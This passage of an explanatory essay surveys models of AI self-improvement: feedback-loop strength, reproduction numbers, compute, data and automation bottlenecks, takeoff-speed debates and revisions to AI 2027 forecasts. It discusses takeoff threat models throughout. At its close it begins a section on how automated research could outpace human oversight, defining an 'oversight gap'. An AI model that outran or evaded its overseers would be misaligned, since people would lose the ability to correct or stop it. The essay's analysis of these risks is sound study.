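Money creates further loops. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which make AI better again. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. With a software loop of strength 0.6, progress could still accelerate by itself if the economic loops contributed more than 0.4. The economic loops would work more slowly, however, because data centres take time to build.

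Self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become ever faster at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while making only ordinary progress in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities.

### A reproduction number for improvements

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects, and the disease spreads if it is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for AI research:

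R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

- a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got lost on the way.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment.
- σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves.

Suppose a is 3, σ is 2 and χ is 0.5, because slow reviews and failed tests hold back half of the potential gain. R_AI is then 0.75, so each improvement leads to another roughly three-quarters as large, and the effect eventually dies out. If the company keeps the same AI model but gets better at testing and using the model's ideas, so that χ rises to 0.8, R_AI passes the threshold to reach 1.2 and the effect grows with each round.

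R_AI equals r, which is λ ÷ β, if AI does all the research, none of the gain is lost, and capability means the logarithm of software quality. R_AI has the advantage that it also applies while people are still involved.

Fast progress does not prove that R_AI is above 1. A company can improve its models faster by hiring more people or buying more chips, without strengthening the feedback. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled therefore doesn't show whether the company has passed the threshold. R_AI could also rise slightly above 1 some time before anyone noticed an acceleration. Burtsev argues that researchers should measure whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

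A group of companies can pass the threshold even if none of them does so alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.6 of the original at that company and 0.5 at the other, which copies the idea. Each company's own reproduction number is 0.6, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1, which regulators would miss if they examined each company separately.

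R_AI can also fall again. In Burtsev's scenarios, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, so even a strong acceleration eventually ends. A major new method could raise the limit and start another acceleration. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so these scenarios show what could happen and are not forecasts.

### Could growth become infinite?

If r stays above 1, the loop equation predicts infinite software quality by a definite date. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Physical limits would make the equation inaccurate before that date.

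Ord's main result is that growth can be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote. The loop equation hides this possibility because it allows only powers of A. A slightly different equation gives another result:

dA/dt = A × log A

If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time and about 25 million after two. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at any given time. Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others shared their results.

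AI improves in steps. A company builds a system, uses it to build the next one, and can benefit from the new system only when it is ready. The time this takes is the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, such as a week, only a limited number of generations can fit into a year. Each can be enormously better than the last, but a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Even if AI improved continuously, few equations would give infinite growth in a finite time.

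A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the times add up to a finite total. In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs doing this work then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their sum would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

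If no generation in Solomonoff's model can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips, the first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one also takes three months. The asymptote disappears, but computers still become 16 times faster every year after that.

Chan and colleagues' example has the same problem. By the fifth doubling, software quality doubles in about six weeks, while a full training run can take three months or more. To keep up this pace, a company would have to improve its AI by more than a factor of two in each generation or find a faster improvement loop, such as repeatedly post-training the same model. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

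Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit. An equation with a vertical asymptote could therefore fit the second phase well but give badly wrong predictions for the later phases.

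The choice of scale can also make growth look more or less explosive. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But each fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so progress measured in odds is exponential. AI researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, so whether AI is improving faster than exponentially may depend on which reasonable scale is used.

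Because of these problems, Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A loop strength above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the strength could later fall. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Even if a company's growth never became faster than exponential, it could still be moving dangerously fast, for instance if it steadily progressed at ten times the pace of human research.

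## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

The loop equation assumes that a company needs only researchers to improve its software. Research also takes chips, data and time, and a shortage of any of them could slow the loop even if r is above 1.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week. AI then gives it the equivalent of 100,000 researchers but no more chips, so each one can run only one experiment every 100 weeks. They can partly make up for this by designing experiments more carefully and dropping weak ideas before testing them. Sceptics reply that the remaining ideas still need testing, which takes compute.

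Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. If compute and labour start at 1 and matter equally, the formula is:

research effort = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

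(If the elasticity is exactly 1, research effort is the square root of compute × labour.) With compute fixed at 1, extra labour has very different effects:

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | About 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

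If the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires only that r be above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs matter equally, r has to be above 2. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion.

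To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff and a company doubles its compute per employee, the elasticity is 1. If the company quadruples it, the elasticity is 2.

Whitfill and Wu calculated the elasticity in two ways. When they used total research compute, they got 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and employees can easily replace each other.

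When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Large experiments had become more expensive even though chips had become cheaper. For example, if the largest training run needs ten times as much compute and the price of compute halves, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Companies kept paying for large experiments, and the share of their spending that went to wages fell, as would be expected if their researchers could not manage without them.

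Data from the same companies and years therefore give opposite answers, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, millions of AI researchers on fixed hardware would achieve little.

The data are too weak to settle this, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of possible large experiments constant, so they warn that the −0.10 could be badly wrong. The 2.58 is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

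The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. By itself, this only gives the company a better starting point. To keep the loop going, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments and think that further research could plausibly improve them. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

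Some ideas also look unimpressive in a small test. Chan and colleagues cite *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which found that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when compute is low. A team that tried it only on small models could easily have underrated it.

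This is one reason r could be lower on fixed hardware than past estimates suggest. But the transformer was an unusually important invention, so it may be a poor guide to how much future improvements will depend on scale.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. AI learns to do 95 of them instantly, but the other 5 still need a person. The project now takes 5 hours, so it is 20 times as fast, and no further improvement in the automated part can make it faster. The general formula is:

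speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not automated + share automated ÷ speed of AI relative to people)

If AI does 95% of the work on a project ten times as fast as people, and people do the other 5% at their usual speed, the whole project goes only 6.9 times as fast. If the AI is a hundred times as fast as people, the project goes 16.8 times as fast, and however fast the AI gets, the limit is 20. Moving staff to the remaining work does not raise this limit, because researchers who used to spend 5% of their time on that work and now spend all of it get through 20 times as much.

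Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. By the same formula, making that 26% instant and changing nothing else would have made the work as a whole about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helped with the other 74%.

At a ceiling of 20, a decade of research could still take only six months. The ceiling also rises as AI learns more tasks, reaching 100 if AI can do 99% of the work instantly. How much this limit slows the feedback loop therefore depends on how fast the share of work that needs people shrinks.

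*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) considers research on both software and hardware. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, if automation advances fast enough in both areas, it could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even though some tasks still resist automation.

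This is a good answer to the claim that a few tasks that are hard to automate must stop the loop, but it is a mathematical result. The paper gives conditions under which research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time, and Ord's objections to infinite growth apply to this result too. An explosion that needs better hardware would also have to wait for chip factories. Chan and colleagues say that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

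In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to master AI research soon and compares the field with mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to combine ideas from different fields, and that its results are similarly easy to check.

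The comparison is strongest for small programming and optimisation problems. A computer can check a formal proof without training a new model, but testing an idea for improving a large model may require an expensive experiment. If so, the shortage of compute would also limit how much AI could practise. Smith also reports the writer Theo Jaffee's conclusion, based on OpenAI's own data, that AI has not yet fully automated even smaller research tasks.

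### Running out of data

Developers have trained their models largely on internet data and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate to an AI system how to do something better than any person can.

Models can produce some of the missing data by learning from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. This method partly suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and measure whether a small model learns faster. A biologist, by contrast, may wait weeks for an experimental result that is still ambiguous.

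Trends suggest that internet data will grow slowly, but the idea that practice can replace it in most fields is closer to a guess. A data shortage could make progress uneven. AI might become far better at improving software while its knowledge of biology advanced only as fast as laboratory work. That would not necessarily stop the loop, which depends on better software.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a more optimistic scenario in which automated researchers generate new training data within a few months, then develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. Such an algorithm would largely remove the data shortage, because people learn to reason from far less text than a language model needs. But the scenario starts after AI has automated its own research, and a data shortage could still delay that automation.

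### Waiting for results

A full training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers do not shorten it. If a company spends three months developing a model and three months training it, it can release a new model every six months. Making the development instant with AI would cut that to three months, but adding more AI researchers would not cut it further. The AI researchers could still use the time while a model trains to make the next one a bigger improvement.

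Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around the delay caused by long training runs. A company could keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. It could also use better algorithms to shorten its runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in six weeks instead of twelve, but it gives up the better model that twelve weeks would have produced. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop or how much these methods could help.

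Some research steps also have to happen in order. If a project has ten steps that each take a day and depend on the result of the one before, a million researchers would need ten days, as one would. Faster researchers would help more than additional ones. Patel estimates that AI already works at about ten times human speed, which would cut the ten days to one. But thinking faster saves little if each step includes an experiment that runs for most of the day.

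Chan and colleagues warn that the usual equations may fail for extremely large workforces, citing Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026). Taken literally, those equations predict that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in a finite time. That is impossible if some problems can't be solved until others have been. This is one reason to distrust the calculation in which 20 million AI researchers made progress 400,000 times as fast.

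Large groups of agents may also waste much of their effort. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and compute will lead to more wasted and repeated work. It also draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. The equations already allow for both effects, through λ and β, but the estimates of λ and β are based on human researchers, so they are weak evidence of how well millions of AI agents could divide up the work.

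Physical limits will eventually end an intelligence explosion, because chips can do only so many calculations per second and algorithms cannot become more efficient forever. Nobody knows how much AI could improve before reaching those limits. If they are far away, they would not prevent an explosion.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and warned that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

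Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback loop on a scale where a loop at 1 sustains itself. Their rough estimate was 0.6, while Naam's estimate corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2. The gap could easily come from the most uncertain part of their calculation, the increase in research productivity from better AI. They estimated an increase of about 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With their other numbers unchanged, an increase of only about 1.5% to 3% per point would give a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

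That would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but METR's trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge such gains. The loop could therefore be much weaker than 0.6. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an explosion, but they think the newest systems are probably approaching that point.

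In Smith's summary, Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

METR's reports of November 2026 are the most direct evidence on that last point. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is evidence against Naam's view, at least for one company. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss also shows a sharp acceleration in 2026. Both results could have causes other than AI speeding up research.

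Anthropic's acceleration may show that the company was catching up. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may reflect its later use of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration would be much too high.

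The forum user gw (2026) offers a similar explanation for OpenAI in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. In this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used compute it had not been able to use before. OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research, which fits this timing. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

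*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also notes that pretraining loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December.

Broader measures give Naam more support. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that OpenAI's loss data break with the earlier trend, while two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, do not. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output.

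Time horizons do not clearly show a new acceleration either. Chan and colleagues estimate that they have doubled about every three months since 2024, and Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, though on a new set of tasks. So Naam's claim looks doubtful for Anthropic but is still defensible for the industry.

METR's evidence on rising costs is less direct. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but the company removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. Their model also suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

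Progress can speed up even as its costs rise. A company can double its pace if AI helps its researchers while investors pay for more compute. But a feedback loop that needs ever more outside money does not yet sustain itself, so METR could be right about the acceleration and Naam could also be right that the loop is too weak.

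## How fast a takeoff would be

If AI can keep improving itself despite these obstacles, the takeoff could still last from days to decades. The longer it lasts, the more time people have to notice that something is going wrong and to act. Writers often misunderstand each other about its length because they measure different things, and they share few terms. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) compared the terms in publications since Good's and found that later writers never adopted most of them.

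### Two ways to time a takeoff

One way to measure the speed of a takeoff is to count the time from when AI can do all the research at an AI company to when superintelligence exists. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. People now tend to call any takeoff of a year or less fast, including those lasting months, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

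Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that long ago are largely guesswork, but they suggest that growth has usually sped up in stages.

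The two methods can give different answers, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units a year and AI adds 2, 10, 50 and 250 units in successive years. Total output is 102, 110, 150 and 350. The economy more than doubles in the last year, after growing by only about half between the first year and the third. Christiano's test counts this takeoff as fast, even though AI output grew by the same factor every year.

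The economy could also lag far behind the technology. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that better models may do less to remove barriers to adoption than people assume. The first method is more useful for the question of control, because a company could lose control of a superintelligence before selling anything.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy used a mixture of the two. It measured the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated that this would take about three years and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

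### The case for a sudden jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, made the best-known case for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and took human evolution as evidence that these returns can be high. Human brains are only three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and evolving them did not require ever-stronger natural selection, yet only humans built cities and spacecraft.

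*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an earlier, stronger version of the argument, in which the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, beyond which a machine would suddenly become far more powerful.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but it is a poor guide to how suddenly AI will improve. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large and easy gain in that ability could go unused for millions of years. AI companies constantly test their models for useful abilities, so they are much less likely to overlook such a gain. Humans also needed tens of thousands of years of accumulated culture to get from larger brains to spacecraft.

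In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured an AI rewriting its own code. Lermen notes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that current systems have no special insight into their own workings. They help build a successor, much as human researchers do, and training that successor can take months. This makes a takeoff within hours much less plausible than it seemed in 2008, but hardly affects the case for one within a year.

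Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is how much skilled effort goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As in the loop equation, progress speeds up if AI adds to the effort faster than improvements get harder to find.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low near the human level, for example if a single missing insight was holding back an otherwise capable system. So far, though, AI has taken over research in stages, starting with code. Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is hard to dispute, but it can't be used to predict the speed of a takeoff until someone measures both quantities. Estimates of r are an attempt to do that, and they are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown.

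### The case for a gradual rise

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argued that progress comes from many small contributions that people share, sell and copy, so one project would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

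Hanson's description of progress has held up fairly well. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, for instance, most of the better AI solutions combined known methods. But his argument is mainly about who gets ahead, and it doesn't rule out rapid progress overall. Millions of AI researchers could make a great many small contributions in a month. If they all worked for one company that kept its methods secret, that company could also pull ahead.

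Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a different reason to expect a gradual rise, which is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Just before the first extremely capable AI, there should be AI that is almost as capable and already has enormous effects on economic growth and military power. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that people who expect a fast takeoff and those who expect a slow one disagree mostly about what happens before powerful AI arrives.

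The first part of this argument fits events well. According to METR, Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled by October 2026, long before AI could do all of the company's research. The second part fits less well, because AI that can do much of the work at a leading laboratory has not yet radically transformed the world economy. A laboratory can use a new model the day it is ready, while other firms may need years to reorganise around it. If a better model arrives every few months, the slightly worse one it replaces may never have time to transform the economy.

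Gradual progress can also be quick. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. World output will not double before then, so such a takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's own test, unless the economy took several years to respond to superintelligence.

### Software, chips and the whole economy

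How fast an intelligence explosion can go depends on what AI has to improve to keep it going.

| What AI improves | What takes the most time | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs, which take days to months | One AI company with enough chips |
| Software and chips | Designing chips and building factories, which can take years | Also chip designers, manufacturers and their suppliers in several countries |
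| The whole economy | Building mines, power stations and robots, probably over many years | Much of the world's industry, and the governments that regulate it |

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on software, where the feedback loop is fastest. A single company could go through a software intelligence explosion in its existing data centres without asking outsiders for anything. An explosion that needed new chips would be much harder to hide, because the company would have to order them, find electricity for them and often get permission to build.

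The slower loops could also become the main driver of progress if the software loop weakened. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model left out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, but raised the chance of getting there in under a year only from 26% to 30%. These adjustments are personal judgement, but a larger increase for the three-year figure makes sense if new factories take more than a year to speed up AI progress.

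### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed forecast of a fast takeoff. It describes a fictional company that automates its research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people at nearly everything, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

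Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the length of the takeoff separately. They assumed that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow after that.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms the best human coders | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
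| AI outperforms the best human AI researchers | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| AI is vastly better than those researchers | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The estimate for each step is the time people would need without AI's help, divided by the speed-up. A step that would take human researchers nineteen years would take about nine months at 25 times the speed and about four weeks at 250 times. In the simulation, this step took about four months because the speed-up grew along the way.

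Their median takeoff was about a year, but the inputs are mostly guesses, as they acknowledged. Their 80% interval for the last human-only step ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and the one for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new median forecast for fully automated coding was three to five years later than the old one, and the median takeoff was slower. The old timelines model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

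The new model emphasises research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In its median case, better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration after full automation, because each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings took less time.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group also compared its scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. By August 2026, the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It had also started to simulate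 the training needed to put better software into use, which lowered its estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's.

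METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the whole group's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the company in the *AI 2027* scenario reached five months later. In August, the chance of this by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think that AI able to replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

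A result that surprising is a good reason to change a model, but the 1.7 depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which others dispute. The group's methods also give different dates for an AI that can replace every researcher. Its main model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a lot.

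Most of these revisions are about when a takeoff would start. There is much less evidence about how long it would last, because no company has fully automated its research.

### What other forecasters expect

Surveys of experts are weak evidence about the speed of a takeoff. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. These achievements are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly reflects how the questions were worded. The survey also predates today's AI agents.

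A 2025 survey asked for forecasts about a year ahead, which are easier to check. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' revenue to be only about half of what it turned out to be. Cotra came third out of more than 400 participants, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. That is a good reason to take Cotra's judgement seriously, though forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is not much like forecasting an intelligence explosion.

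METR introduced its pilot study of forecasters, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by projecting that AI agents may match people at months-long research projects in under a decade. That projection now looks cautious, because a time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in about 15 months. This estimate applies only to tasks whose answers are easy to check.

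Well-informed people still disagree about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance within three years, because the evidence for a strong feedback loop on fixed compute seemed too weak. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers other sceptics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

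### From doubled progress to superintelligence within a year

Cotra's extrapolation of November 2026 takes the calculation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers and adds a fourth step:

1. METR found that Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled, so software must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
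3. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the figure may be 10 by now.
4. Better AI speeds up researchers further, which produces better AI. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The starting figure is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3 times. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) adds that a company about to go public has an interest in appearing to accelerate.

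The first step also depends on how much of the old pace came from software. If software and compute contributed equally, software has to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast. With an acceleration of 1.3 and equal contributions, software would be improving only 1.6 times as fast, and the second step would give a labour speed-up of about 2.6.

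Equal weights for labour and compute are convenient, but nobody has measured them well. Other weights change the result considerably:

| Weight of labour | Labour speed-up needed for 2 times the software progress | Labour speed-up needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| One-half | 4 | 9 |
| One-third | 8 | 27 |

If labour has a low weight, AI must already have helped researchers a great deal, but further help will achieve less. Another tenfold speed-up in labour would make software progress 3.2 times as fast if labour's weight is one-half, but only 2.2 times as fast if it is one-third.

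Cotra also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. If Anthropic gave its researchers twice as much compute as the old trend predicted, a labour speed-up of 2 to 4.5 times would explain the same progress. Tadepalli's argument that Anthropic had good reason to expand this compute therefore seriously challenges the second step.

The third step is sound in principle, though Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

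The fourth step matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Suppose the labour speed-up is 10 now and doubles every four months, about as fast as the estimates in Anthropic's staff polls rose between April and October 2026. It would reach 80 after a year. If the weights are equal and software is now improving at three times its old rate, that year would bring about three years of progress at the old pace, compared with two if the speed-up stayed at 10. This estimate is probably too high because it ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

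For superintelligence to arrive within a year, it would therefore have to be only about three years away at the old pace, or the labour speed-up would have to grow even faster than the polls suggest. Both are possible, but METR's finding does not establish either.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI is speeding up research more than expected and considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before. Davidson argues that if AI did not cause the acceleration, research effort must produce more progress than people thought, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up. Either a larger speedup from AI or more progress per unit of research effort would strengthen the feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research.

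But Davidson thinks the matter "could still go either way". A doubled pace counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without more compute, but it does not test the milder view that limited compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. At five times today's pace, for example, a decade of progress would take two years, even if the loop never accelerated further.

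## How automated AI research weakens human control

Faster AI research would cause people to lose control only if their oversight fell too far behind the work. If an AI company made ten years of progress in one year, but its staff still understood the new systems and could correct or stop them, people would still be in control.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call this shortfall the oversight gap:

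oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

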